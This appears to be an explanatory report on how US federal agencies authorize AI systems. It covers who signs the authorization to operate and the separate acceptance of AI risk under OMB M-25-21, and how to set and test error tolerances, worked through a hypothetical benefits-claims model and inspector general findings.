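# Authorizing AI systems in government: who signs, how much risk they may accept, and whether fair and transparent operation can be a condition

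## What an authorization to operate is, and what AI adds to it

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a signed decision by a senior US federal official, called the authorizing official, that a particular information system may run on stated terms. By signing, the official accepts, by name, the risk that remains after the agency has put its safeguards in place. A federal information system needs an ATO before it goes into service, whether it handles payroll or claims for public benefits, and whether the agency or a contractor runs it.

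The authorization procedure is older than the current generation of AI, and its designers had break-ins, leaks and outages in mind. An agency still needs the authorization for a system that includes a machine-learning model. But a model can harm people even when none of these things happens, and the White House budget office has separate rules for that kind of harm. The current version dates from April 2025.

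Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year. A model trained on past claims scores each new one and flags some for a manual check, which delays payment and can end in denial. Someone has to sign an authorization to operate before the agency turns the model on.

### Why a named official has to answer

The legal basis for an authorization to operate is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). In the U.S. Code section titled *Federal agency responsibilities*, Congress makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems in proportion to the harm that could result from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Senior officials under the agency head must assess that harm, choose a matching level of security, test the safeguards periodically and "cost-effectively reduce risks to an acceptable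 level." The section does not define "acceptable" or mention an authorization to operate.

The authorization requirement comes from Circular A-130, the policy on managing federal information that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised in 2016. Under the circular, each agency designates senior officials to authorize its systems. No system may operate until one of them has determined the risk and explicitly accepted it. This includes risk to individuals, other organizations and the nation, as well as to the agency.

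A person has to sign because every sizable system has weaknesses, and someone must decide which ones the agency will accept. Engineers can describe a weakness and assessors can grade it, but neither group is in a position to decide whether it is worth accepting in order to pay claims on time. Without a signature, the agency would still make that choice by default when somebody switched the system on. In its online guide *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the technical guidance for this process, says the purpose of the step is accountability.

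A control is a technical or procedural safeguard that a system must have and that an assessor can check. In the claims system, one control might be that a caseworker's account closes on the day the caseworker leaves. Suppose the assessor finds that accounts stay open for three days after that. The agency records the fault and a repair date in a list called a plan of action and milestones. Until the fault is fixed, there is a small chance that a former employee will read claimants' files. That chance is part of the residual risk, which is all the risk that remains with the controls in place.

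The authorizing official learns about the residual risk from the authorization package. The package contains at least the security plan, the privacy plan, the assessments of the security and privacy controls, and any plans of action. The official approves or refuses based on the package, and the approval is the authorization.

### The seven steps

OMB requires agencies to make this decision using the Risk Management Framework. The current version, in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), has seven steps. For the claims system, they would run roughly as follows.

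1. **Prepare.** The agency assigns roles, states how much risk it is willing to bear, and settles what the claims system is for and where its boundary runs.
2. **Categorize.** Officials rate the damage that a loss of the data or the service would do; because the system holds personal information, OMB generally expects a moderate or high rating for confidentiality.
3. **Select.** Security and privacy staff choose controls to match, such as encryption of bank details and a log of who opened which claim.
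4. **Implement.** Engineers build the controls in and record how each one works.
5. **Assess.** An assessor tests whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the result that the agency wanted from them.
6. **Authorize.** The authorizing official reads the package, decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, and signs or refuses.
7. **Monitor.** The agency keeps testing the controls, documents changes to the system and its surroundings, and reports on its condition.

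After the first step, the order can vary. A change to a running system, such as a retrained claims model, may also send the agency back to an earlier step.

NIST designed the framework to be technology neutral, so agencies can apply the same process to any type of information system and vary only the controls and how they test them. In its 2025 AI memorandum, discussed below, OMB reminds agencies that they must still follow the authorization requirements of Circular A-130 for AI systems. On paper, then, the claims model goes through the same seven steps as a payroll database.

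### What the process was built to judge

The steps are meant to provide information security, which has three parts in federal law. Confidentiality means that only the people who should see information can see it. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means that people can get and use it when they need to. OMB added privacy responsibilities to the framework in 2016, and NIST worked them into the procedure in the 2018 revision.

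Privacy in this setting covers more than secrecy. NIST points out that people can suffer from processing the agency has fully authorized, for instance when nobody tells them it is happening, or when a permitted disclosure embarrasses or stigmatizes them. Including privacy therefore widens the authorization process to consider effects on the people whose data the system processes, though it does not cover everything that can go wrong for them.

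In the claims example, using invented numbers, 96,000 of the 100,000 claims are sound. Of those, 80,000 come from people who had one steady employer and 16,000 from people who had several short jobs. The model's false positive rate, the share of sound claims it wrongly flags, is 2% for the first group and 10% for the second. Each group therefore has 1,600 wrongly delayed payments, for a total of 3,200. People with several jobs file a sixth of the sound claims but suffer half of the mistaken delays. One possible cause is that investigators in past years looked harder at claimants with many employers and so found more problems among them, and the model, trained on those investigators' files, learned to treat many employers as a warning sign.

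The system meets all four aims. No outsider has read a claimant's file, and nobody has tampered with the records or the scores. Even a bad score counts as intact under the law if the system stores it unaltered. The service is up every working day. The agency has published a proper privacy notice and uses the data only for the purpose it announced. An assessor could therefore pass every control, even though a person with three part-time jobs would still be five times as likely as a neighbor with one job to wait for money that is due.

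A persistent privacy assessor might address part of the problem by arguing that a flag stigmatizes people. In a footnote, NIST also lets each organization decide whether to consider a system's effects on people's behavior as a risk to their autonomy. None of the four aims calls for anyone to compare the 2% with the 10%. A later section discusses the dispute over whether the authorizing official may ask for that comparison anyway.

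None of this is unique to AI, since a rule written by a person can be just as unfair. But people can read a written rule and object to it, whereas a trained model may delay people with several employers without containing an explicit rule to do so. The pattern shows up only when someone measures the results by group, and it can shift when the mix of claimants changes, even if nobody has changed the software.

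### OMB's separate rules for AI

OMB addressed harms of this sort in a separate memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 3, 2025), which replaced M-24-10. Its requirements apply to the functions of a system that implement or rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them. Its basic unit is the AI use case, meaning a particular use of AI for a particular purpose, and one system may host many use cases.

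The definition of AI is broad. It leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, but OMB adds that no system is too simple to qualify. A short formula fitted to past claims would qualify, as would a large neural network.

OMB defines the risks from using AI as risks to the efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness or lawfulness of a decision or action. The definition excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that go into a model, which the authorization process already existed to protect.

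The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- people's ability to get essential government services or resources;
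- people's health and safety;
- public safety or critical infrastructure;
- strategic assets, among them classified or otherwise sensitive information.

OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI output is a principal basis for what the agency does. The list includes deciding claims for critical benefits and detecting fraud against government services, so the claims model is presumed to be high-impact. An official who believes it is not high-impact must say so in writing to the Chief AI Officer, who oversees the agency's use of AI.

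Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on whether the AI output is a "principal basis" for the outcome. OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but also that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the outcome. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, offered a working test for federal hiring, which MeriTalk reported in *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. OPM generally does not regard the AI output as a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides from it, but the use is high-impact if the official merely approves the output.

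OPM was writing about hiring, but its test is also useful for benefits. A caseworker who reviews the whole file before denying a claim may take the denial outside the definition. The delay is harder to exclude, because it begins when the model flags the claim, before any person has looked at it, and the flag is then the only basis for it. If a late benefit payment counts as a significant effect, as it surely does for a family behind on rent, the model is high-impact however careful the caseworker is.

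For high-impact AI, OMB requires seven minimum practices:

1. **Pre-deployment testing:** test the AI against expected real-world outcomes, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks.
2. **AI impact assessment:** document the purpose, data, likely effects, costs and independent review, with the signature of the person accepting the risk.
3. **Ongoing monitoring:** look for harmful effects and for changes in the AI, its data or its setting after deployment.
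4. **Human training:** make sure that operators can interpret the output and act on it properly.
5. **Human oversight:** keep people able to intervene and accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Remedies or appeals:** give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. **Public feedback:** let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say.

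Agencies had one year, until April 2026, to document that they follow these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue the AI function. The exceptions are small, time-limited pilots that the Chief AI Officer has certified and uses covered by a written waiver, which only that officer can grant.

The practices would probably reveal the 2% and the 10%, since the impact assessment has to cover effects on civil rights and any planned measures against unlawful discrimination. But they would not determine what the agency must do about the gap. None of them sets a number, and several include a qualifier such as "where feasible." An agency could test the claims model, find the gap, document it, have someone sign, and go ahead.

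M-25-21 appears to still be in force, unamended. The White House list of OMB memoranda through late June 2026 includes no title indicating that it has been amended or replaced, and OPM was still applying it at the end of August. The closest addition is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers contract terms for large language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Newer documents may use different terminology, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI. The National Law Review notes that the new term covers the same technologies for now and that agencies need not reissue older documents.

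The benefits agency therefore has to obtain two acceptances of risk for one model. OMB states that accepting the risk of an AI use case is separate from authorizing the information system and does not supersede that authorization. The agency first has to find out who signs each acceptance. It then has to decide how much risk is tolerable in a model with no track record, since neither Congress nor OMB has given it a figure. It also has to establish whether an authorizing official can make fair and transparent treatment of claimants a condition of running the system.

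## Finding out who must sign

The claims agency needs two signatures, and the rules are much more specific about who must give the first than the second. NIST allows only a senior federal official or executive to grant the authorization to operate, which excludes junior staff and the vendor whose cloud will host the model. Because the accepted risk includes risk to individuals, that official is also formally responsible for what happens to claimants.

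The quickest way to find out who must sign is to check the agency's written designation of its authorizing officials. Some agencies have only one authorizing official. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer (CIO) signs for every system in production.

### What the authorizing official does

NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) sorts the tasks of the Risk Management Framework by role. The authorizing official has tasks at every step except implementation, and some of the early decisions matter as much as the signature.

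The official also determines the authorization boundary, the line around everything the authorization covers. Suppose the boundary includes the claims database and the caseworkers' screens but excludes the vendor's training of the model. The assessors will then test the database and the screens, but the package may contain nothing about how the vendor retrains the model.

The official also approves the system's security category and the set of controls, including any departures from the standard set and any restrictions on use. Before that, the official must judge whether the security and privacy plans correctly identify the risks, including risks to individuals, and recommend changes if they do not. The official decides how independent the assessors must be, approves their test plan and identifies the findings that need immediate action.

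When the package arrives, the official works with the senior security and privacy officials to determine how large the remaining risk is, and consults the agency's risk executive. The official then accepts or refuses the risk. An acceptance comes with terms and conditions, which are limits or restrictions that the system's owner must follow. It also has an end date unless the system is under ongoing authorization. After launch, the official reads the monitoring reports and orders a new authorization if a significant change, such as a retrained model, makes one necessary.

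A system that runs on a vendor's cloud requires another decision. NIST's authorization control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires the official to accept the controls a system inherits from elsewhere before the system starts operating. In the claims example, these would include the locks on the vendor's data center. CMS decides separately on outside services, through an "authorization to use". An agency that followed the CMS model could therefore end up with three acceptances for the claims tool: one for the system, one for the cloud service and one for the AI.

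### Why the official cannot hand the decision down

The authorizing official may appoint a designated representative, who can take over any of these duties except accepting the risk and signing the decision. The representative can even determine the risk on the official's behalf. In the earlier example, a representative could establish that departed caseworkers' accounts stay open for three days and that misuse is unlikely, but only the official could accept that risk for the agency.

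NIST states this rule in the crosswalk without arguing for it, but two reasons are easy to supply. First, the representative may be the agency's senior information security officer, who knows the controls well but does not run the benefits program and is badly placed to weigh an unfixed weakness against late payments. Second, if senior officials could delegate the signature, the task would tend to fall to somebody too junior to hold up a launch, and the senior official would get the credit for the launch without bearing any of the risk.

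CMS is stricter still and makes no provision for anyone but the CIO to take responsibility for this step. The rule does not determine who reads the package, however. At CMS, the package goes through the business owner, the developer, a cyber risk advisor, a security and privacy officer, a privacy specialist and the central security and privacy staff, then the chief information security officer, and finally the CIO. It usually includes an executive summary, and a CIO who signs for every system in the agency probably relies heavily on it.

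### The people around the signature

The system owner, the risk executive and the senior agency official for privacy can all influence the authorization decision, but none of them can authorize the system. The system owner assembles the authorization package, assesses the system's risks and takes the system offline when its deficiencies require it. The risk executive, a role that NIST describes as a function, looks at risk across the whole organization, because small risks that an agency accepts one at a time can together be too much. For a system that processes personal information, the senior agency official for privacy approves the security category and reviews the package before the authorizing official decides.

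OMB has set up a second group of roles for AI. Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer, who at the larger agencies must hold senior executive rank or its equivalent. The officer is responsible for the process that determines which uses are high-impact, for tracking those uses and for overseeing compliance. The larger agencies also need an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Its members must include people responsible for cybersecurity, budget, legal advice, privacy and civil rights, among other fields. OMB wants the board to coordinate and govern AI use but does not require it to approve individual uses.

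OMB requires agencies to let "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" accept the AI risk, so neither the Chief AI Officer nor the board has to do it. In a footnote, OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use case. In the claims agency, that would probably be the director of claims. The official who accepts the risk signs the AI impact assessment after an independent reviewer has commented on it.

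### Two signatures for one tool

One system can have several signatories because the authorization covers the whole system, while the AI acceptance covers only one use case. If the claims system also contains a chatbot and a tool that reads scanned payslips, it still needs only one authorization, but each of the three AI functions may have its own signatory.

The rules also differ on how senior the signer must be. NIST keeps the authorization with a senior official. OMB wants AI risk accepted at the lowest appropriate level, and it directs agencies to write policies that let agency heads delegate risk acceptance to officials throughout the agency. The conflict is limited, because someone has to appoint the authorizing official too. NIST forbids the authorizing official from then delegating the authorization to a representative. OMB does not address whether the director of claims could delegate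 acceptance of AI risk to a deputy.

OMB wants lower-level officials to sign so that bureaucratic bottlenecks don't slow decisions. Another argument for this is that the director of claims knows what a delayed payment does to a family, while the CIO may not.

Neither signatory has to read the other's file. OMB told agencies to align their system authorization policies with the memorandum, and an impact assessment should refer to the privacy assessment where relevant. But none of the minimum practices requires agencies to include the AI impact assessment in the authorization package. Suppose the CIO receives a package in which every control has passed, with a note that the program office has completed its AI impact assessment. The CIO concludes that the program office has dealt with the effects on claimants. The director of claims reads in the assessment about the gap between the two false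 positive rates, 2% and 10%, but sees that the system has an authorization to operate and assumes that a senior official has reviewed the gap and found it acceptable. Both sign without breaking a rule, even though nobody has decided whether the gap is tolerable.

Something similar seems to have happened at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which allowed staff to use two general-purpose chat tools with patient health information. VA's inspector general issued a preliminary warning in January and published *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) in June. According to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, VA's AI leadership authorized the tools for clinical use without coordinating with the department's own National Center for Patient Safety. U.S. Medicine reports that VA had not classified either tool as high-impact,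 and that one VA AI leader described OMB's guidance as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level."

The inspector general looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared on an internal site and found that 79 were clinical, most of them for writing clinical notes. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the prompts show that clinical use occurs but not how common it is. The inspector general found that VA had "no means to measure their breadth of use," as quoted by TechTarget. A search of VA's patient safety reports found no mention of AI, but this is weak reassurance because the reporting system had no label for it.

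The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that 73 of 82 AI use cases had no signed authorization to operate, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. The department was not tracking those 73 in its cybersecurity records either. The number of unauthorized systems may be lower, since one system can host several use cases.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had the opposite gap. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general examined five high-impact AI uses that help select cases for IRS staff to work on, and that two had no documented impact assessment. Without an assessment, the person accepting the AI risk has no document to sign. The other three assessments followed guidance older than M-25-21. They may also lack the signature, because explicit risk acceptance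 was one of the 2025 memorandum's additions, according to Langevin (2026) in *Who Governs Government AI?*

### Who decides, who advises and who can stop the claims model

Assume that the benefits agency has made its CIO the authorizing official and its director of claims the person who accepts the AI risk. The model runs on a vendor's cloud. The roles then fall out roughly like this:

| Question | Who decides | Who advises | Who can stop it |
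|---|---|---|---|
| May the claims system run? | CIO | System owner, security and privacy officials, risk executive | CIO, by refusing or withdrawing the authorization; system owner, by taking the system offline |
| May it rely on the vendor's cloud? | CIO, who accepts the inherited controls | Assessors, using the vendor's documents | CIO |
| Is the flagging high-impact? | Program official, under the Chief AI Officer's process | AI governance board | Chief AI Officer, by overturning a finding that it is not |
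| May the model flag claims, given its effects on claimants? | Director of claims | Independent reviewer, Chief AI Officer, civil rights and legal staff | Director of claims, by not signing; Chief AI Officer, if agency policy allows |
| Does a retrained model need a new authorization? | CIO | System owner, who assesses the change | CIO |

The vendor makes none of these decisions, although it holds much of the evidence and can retrain the model. The agency needs a contract that requires the vendor to report any retraining, or the agency will never apply the last row of the table.

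Agencies differ in who can stop an AI system. The National Law Review reports that the Chief AI Officer at VA and the CIO at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will have authority to suspend or terminate AI uses that fall short of the minimum safeguards. If an agency has not settled this in advance, the director of claims may be the only person on the AI side who can switch the model off, and doing so will increase the director's own backlog.

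### Ways of joining the two decisions

An agency could have one person provide both signatures. OMB lets an agency appoint its existing CIO as Chief AI Officer, and the Office of Personnel Management combines the two jobs, according to its *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). If the same CIO also authorized systems and accepted the AI risk, one person would have read both files and could not assume someone else had judged the effects on the public.

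The drawback also appears at OPM, where the CIO's office runs the cloud environment for AI, employs the AI engineers and has "aggressively provisioned" AI assistants to all knowledge workers. A CIO who gave both signatures would largely be approving the office's own work. Langevin also points out that some Chief AI Officers serve in an acting capacity or hold a second, unrelated portfolio with little institutional support.

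The director of claims could instead provide both signatures, if the director is senior enough. NIST's definition requires seniority and authority and does not mention technical training. This arrangement would fit OMB's preference for someone accountable for the mission, but the person responsible for security would know little about it and badly want the system running.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is closer to keeping the decisions apart. Under its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the acting Chief AI Officer works with the officials who oversee high-impact uses to decide whether to grant a waiver, pause the use or halt it, while system authorization continues alongside. But HHS also names its authorization process as a way to ensure ongoing compliance with the AI minimum practices. At CMS, which is part of HHS, the guidance has the CIO judge security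 and privacy risk. CMS last reviewed that guidance in December 2024, before the current AI memorandum, and may have broadened it since. If it has not, HHS is relying on CMS's authorization to ensure compliance with AI practices that the CIO does not examine.

Another option is to send the decision to a board. OPM's AI Governance Board, which the agency's director chairs, reviews impact assessments, decides which systems are high-impact and approves each system's move from one development phase to the next. If a system does not comply, the board may suspend its authorization to operate. This power links the two tracks, because a board that reviews effects on the public can stop a system that has passed every security test.

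Other agencies give groups a narrower role. The National Archives planned a cross-functional team under its Chief AI Officer to decide which AI uses are high-impact (NARA, 2025). Langevin found that the General Services Administration sends waiver requests to both its Chief AI Officer and its board.

Boards are slow, however. OPM's must meet at least quarterly and HHS's at least twice a year, which is fine for approving a launch but not for dealing with a model whose errors double between meetings. Boards also divide responsibility among their members, each of whom can later claim to have had doubts about a decision they approved together. OMB still requires one individual to sign the impact assessment, and OPM's plan does not identify that individual.

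Two signatures in a fixed order would probably work best for the claims agency. The director of claims signs the impact assessment first, and the assessment then goes into the authorization package. This should be easy to arrange, since CMS, for example, already accepts other supporting documents in its packages. The CIO then records in the decision either a personal judgment on the effects on claimants or a statement that the authorization relies on the director's judgment. The board would hear the case only if the two disagreed. The CIO would have more to read, but it would be much harder for either official to assume that the other had judged the effects on claimants.

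### Whether the signatory can answer for the decision

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that authorization requires more than a signature from the right person. The person who authorizes an action must have access to information about the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. There must also be a forum, a body entitled to demand an account of the decision. Hill offers this as a theory and has not tested it on actual organizations, but it works well as a checklist for the two people in the claims agency.

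Long review chains weaken the signer's access to the uncertainty in an analysis. Hill calls this "qualification attrition": caveats get weaker or disappear as staff turn an analysis into a summary and the summary into a recommendation, even though each of them does a reasonable job. In the claims agency, a data scientist might write that the model wrongly flags 10% of sound claims from people with several jobs, and that nobody has tested it on seasonal workers. The impact assessment might then mention "some variation between groups, with further testing planned," and the executive summary that reaches the CIO might read "tested and performing well." The director of claims is better placed than the CIO to see the caveats, because OMB requires the agency to share the independent reviewer's comments with the person who accepts the AI risk.

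Hill asks for an adequate account of the main premises and the unresolved limits, and does not expect an executive to reconstruct every operation of a model. If nobody can supply that account, Hill suggests that narrowing the commitment or making it easier to reverse may be more defensible than adding documentation. The claims agency, for example, could narrow its commitment by starting with one region.

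The CIO clearly has the power to refuse, since denial is one of the formal outcomes of an authorization decision. The director of claims has that power on paper, because the agency must complete the impact assessment before deployment and the assessment is incomplete without a signature. Whether an official can use it in practice depends on rank. A division director can perhaps hold out against a deputy secretary who has promised savings to Congress, but a team leader three levels further down cannot, and "lowest appropriate level" could easily mean the team leader. An agency that pushes the AI signature down too far would create what Elish, cited by Hill, calls a "moral crumple zone," in which the visible human operator takes the blame although effective control lies elsewhere.

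Inspectors general can demand documents and explanations, and Congress can require them to conduct a review, as it did with the VA OIG. OMB can ask for evidence of compliance. Claimants may be able to appeal a decision on their own claim, but M-25-21 does not entitle them to an explanation from the person who accepted the risk of wrongly delaying that claim.

### What happens to someone who signs badly

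As far as the record shows, very little happens to a signatory who accepts a risk that turns out to be unreasonable. M-25-21 contains no penalty for the individual. Signatories remain subject to ordinary management, so they could lose a promotion or a job over a bad decision, but the AI rules add no further consequences.

The inspectors general ended their reviews with recommendations. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that VA agreed to two of the three it received and accepted in principle the third, on oversight of the chatbots. At Agriculture, the auditors called for risk assessments and authorization decisions, according to Jamison's *OIG Finds Cybersecurity, Governance Gaps in USDA AI Systems* (2026), and the department aimed to finish its reforms between June and December 2026. The IRS promised to complete its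 impact assessments by November. None of the coverage mentions a penalty for a named official.

Agencies do not face an automatic penalty for noncompliance either. In a document on the earlier AI memorandum, OMB (2024) responded to a proposal to make budget approvals conditional on compliance. It said it did not think committing to such consequences in advance was necessary or appropriate.

An agency can lose the use of an AI tool that does not meet the minimum practices. After the April 2026 deadline for those practices, the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards, and VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Enforcement was still uneven. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper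 guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

If the claims model went live with its 2% and 10% rates and an inspector general found out two years later, the director of claims could therefore expect an uncomfortable interview, a published report and a deadline for fixing the model. By then, at the same volume of claims, about 3,200 people with several jobs would have waited for money they were owed.

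## Setting a risk tolerance for a system with no track record

Before signing, the CIO and the director of claims must each judge whether the model will make too many mistakes. Neither can look up the limit, so the agency has to choose one. NIST calls this a risk tolerance, the level of risk or degree of uncertainty that an organization will accept. For new AI, the uncertainty matters as much as the level of risk. An agency that accepts 1 wrongful denial per 1,000 claims must also decide how sure it wants to be that the true rate is no higher.

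### How the tolerance reaches the authorizing official

Under NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), an agency's senior leaders, in consultation with the risk executive, write a risk management strategy that includes an "unambiguous expression" of the agency's risk tolerance. Program managers apply the strategy to their own work, and the authorizing official applies it to individual systems with guidance from the risk executive. The agency head may keep the risk executive's role or give it to an official, an office or a board.

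In the benefits agency, the head might declare that denying a valid claim is worse than paying it late. The risk executive could turn that into a limit of 1 wrongful denial per 1,000 claims for all automated steps combined. If the limit applied to each tool separately, four tools could together cause 4 wrongful denials per 1,000 claims. The CIO and the director of claims would then have the same written limit. NIST warns that without one, program owners can end up with different views of risk, and senior leaders cannot easily see how a risk that one program accepts affects the others.

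Monitoring results should also reach the agency's leaders, who may need to reconsider the stated tolerance if the agency is running more risk than it said it would. This is sensible, but it also means that an agency with 250 wrongful denials can raise its limit to 300 instead of reducing the risk.

NIST offers no figure because "there is no correct level of organizational risk tolerance." Tolerance depends on an organization's culture and, to a large extent, its senior leaders' personal attitudes, and it can differ by type of loss. An agency that is too cautious may never get the capabilities its mission needs, while accepting too much risk may make it more efficient for a while but more likely to fail later.

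Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported quite different attitudes to risk among officials at a conference that October. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said the agency has a pretty high tolerance for risk because it is a research body, and that AI has helped it reach the point of failure within days instead of months. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models so that it can trust their output. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop. Rojas would let AI agents run without one if they had minimal privileges and the department had a good risk management framework. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection still wanted people in the loop.

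The difference is probably due partly to who bears the harm of a failure. A failed experiment at NIH takes some of the researchers' time, but they learn from it. A claimant who is wrongly denied gains nothing when the agency learns quickly from the mistake. Rojas's reason instead concerned staffing. By that reasoning, a department's tolerance would rise whenever its budget fell, even if the possible harm stayed the same.

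### What NIST's AI framework asks for

NIST wrote its risk tolerance guidance for information security. For AI, an agency can also use NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is voluntary and covers harm to individuals, groups and society. In the chapter *Framing Risk*, NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance." It says organizations should follow any existing criteria in their sector or profession and, if there are none, "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

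NIST does not explain what risk tolerance would be reasonable, but it says that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt uses up scarce resources. It also says that an organization should safely stop development and deployment when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply where the difficulties of specifying a tolerance remain unresolved.

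The *Govern* chapter of the playbook that accompanies NIST's framework suggests a typical way to apply a tolerance, which is to multiply the impact of a harm by its likelihood and place the score on a scale, such as red, amber and green. If the benefits agency rates both from 1 to 5, it might give a delayed payment an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 5, and a wrongful denial an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2. Both score 10 and get the same color, although a family would experience them very differently. The likelihood of 2 is also a guess, because the agency has never run the model.

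NIST is revising the framework but does not appear to have published a new version yet. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics bears directly on risk tolerance, so that part of the framework may stay the same. NIST will update the playbook after the framework.

### Why a new model strains the method

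An agency can often judge an ordinary security weakness by looking at the history of similar faults and their consequences. NIST notes that less risk-tolerant organizations tend to prefer safeguards with a "proven track record," while more tolerant ones may worry only about threats that their peers have experienced. Neither habit works well for a new model. A less tolerant agency would never be the first to adopt one, and a more tolerant agency would list almost no risks because nobody had used the model before.

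A model's behavior also varies with its input. An assessor who finds that a departed caseworker's account has closed has good evidence about other accounts, because the same mechanism closes them all. A correct score on one claim is much weaker evidence about the next, which may combine a seasonal job, a name change and a gap in earnings in a way that no test case did. For AI agents, which can take many steps and use other software, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may be unable to anticipate or observe every possible failure before deployment.

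The vendor may then change the model. MeriTalk reported that Bill English, CIO and Chief AI Officer at the General Services Administration's inspector general's office, told a July 2026 event that AI systems have changed from what they were weeks or months ago, and that agencies relying only on static assessments are "in trouble." The vendor may also measure risk differently from the agency, or not reveal its method. If an agency cannot see the model or its data, OMB requires the agency to test the system in other ways, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

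The hardest problem is that the agency sets the tolerance but claimants bear most of the harm. A company that tolerates too many thefts from its warehouse loses its own money, so it has a reason to choose carefully. A benefits agency that wrongly denies a claim saves money, at least until the claimant appeals. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects end users and communities, yet it lets the organization set the tolerance.

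NIST's latest draft guidance on enterprise risk may not help much with this. According to *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), it would have organizations express technology risks, including AI risks, in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. A thousand missed rent payments would show up only as a mission failure or bad press. The claims agency would do better to state its tolerance as a number of claimants harmed. It could ask claimants' groups about that number before setting it, as part of the public feedback that OMB already requires, where appropriate, for high-impact AI.

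### How many tests a tolerance requires

Suppose the benefits agency accepts at most 1 wrongful denial per 1,000 claims, which is up to 100 a year if it handles 100,000 claims. Testers run some claims through the whole process, from the model's score to the caseworker's decision, and find no wrongful denials. Is that enough to show that the system meets the limit?

Call the true rate of wrongful denials p. If the test claims are independent, the chance of seeing no wrongful denials in n of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

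(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

By the statistical rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. After 300 error-free tests, the bound is about 1%, so the agency has not ruled out 1,000 wrongful denials a year, ten times its limit. It needs about 3,000 error-free tests to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000. The exact numbers of tests for these two bounds are 299 and 2,995.

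The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model is good enough.

Small test sets are common in AI. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts for eliciting harmful outputs. One of them, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts. A model that produces a harmful output once in every 1,000 tries would have a 73% chance of producing none on that set. Even the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to show that a model stays within a limit of 1 in 1,000.

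Even a model with half the permitted error rate, 1 wrongful denial in 2,000 claims, would get through 3,000 tests without a wrongful denial only about 22% of the time. If the testers find one wrongful denial, the agency needs roughly 4,750 tests in total to show that the error rate is within the limit. An agency that wants a good model to have a fair chance of passing should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

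The agency may be able to test fewer claims by sampling only those the model flags, because the model can contribute to a wrongful denial only if it flags the claim. Suppose it flags 6,000 claims a year, or 6% of the total. A random sample of 3,000 claims would contain about 180 flagged ones, and the other 2,820 would provide no information about wrongful denials that follow from a flag. The testers could instead draw 180 flagged claims at random and follow each to its final outcome. If none ended in a wrongful denial, they would have about the same bound with much less work.

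Setting more than one error limit raises the number of tests needed again. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a system with several "critical gates," such as getting an amount or an identifier exactly right, and the workflow's owner chooses a maximum error rate for each. If the agency had five such limits and wanted 95% confidence in all of them at once, it could require 99% confidence in each. It would then need about 4,600 tests without an error to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

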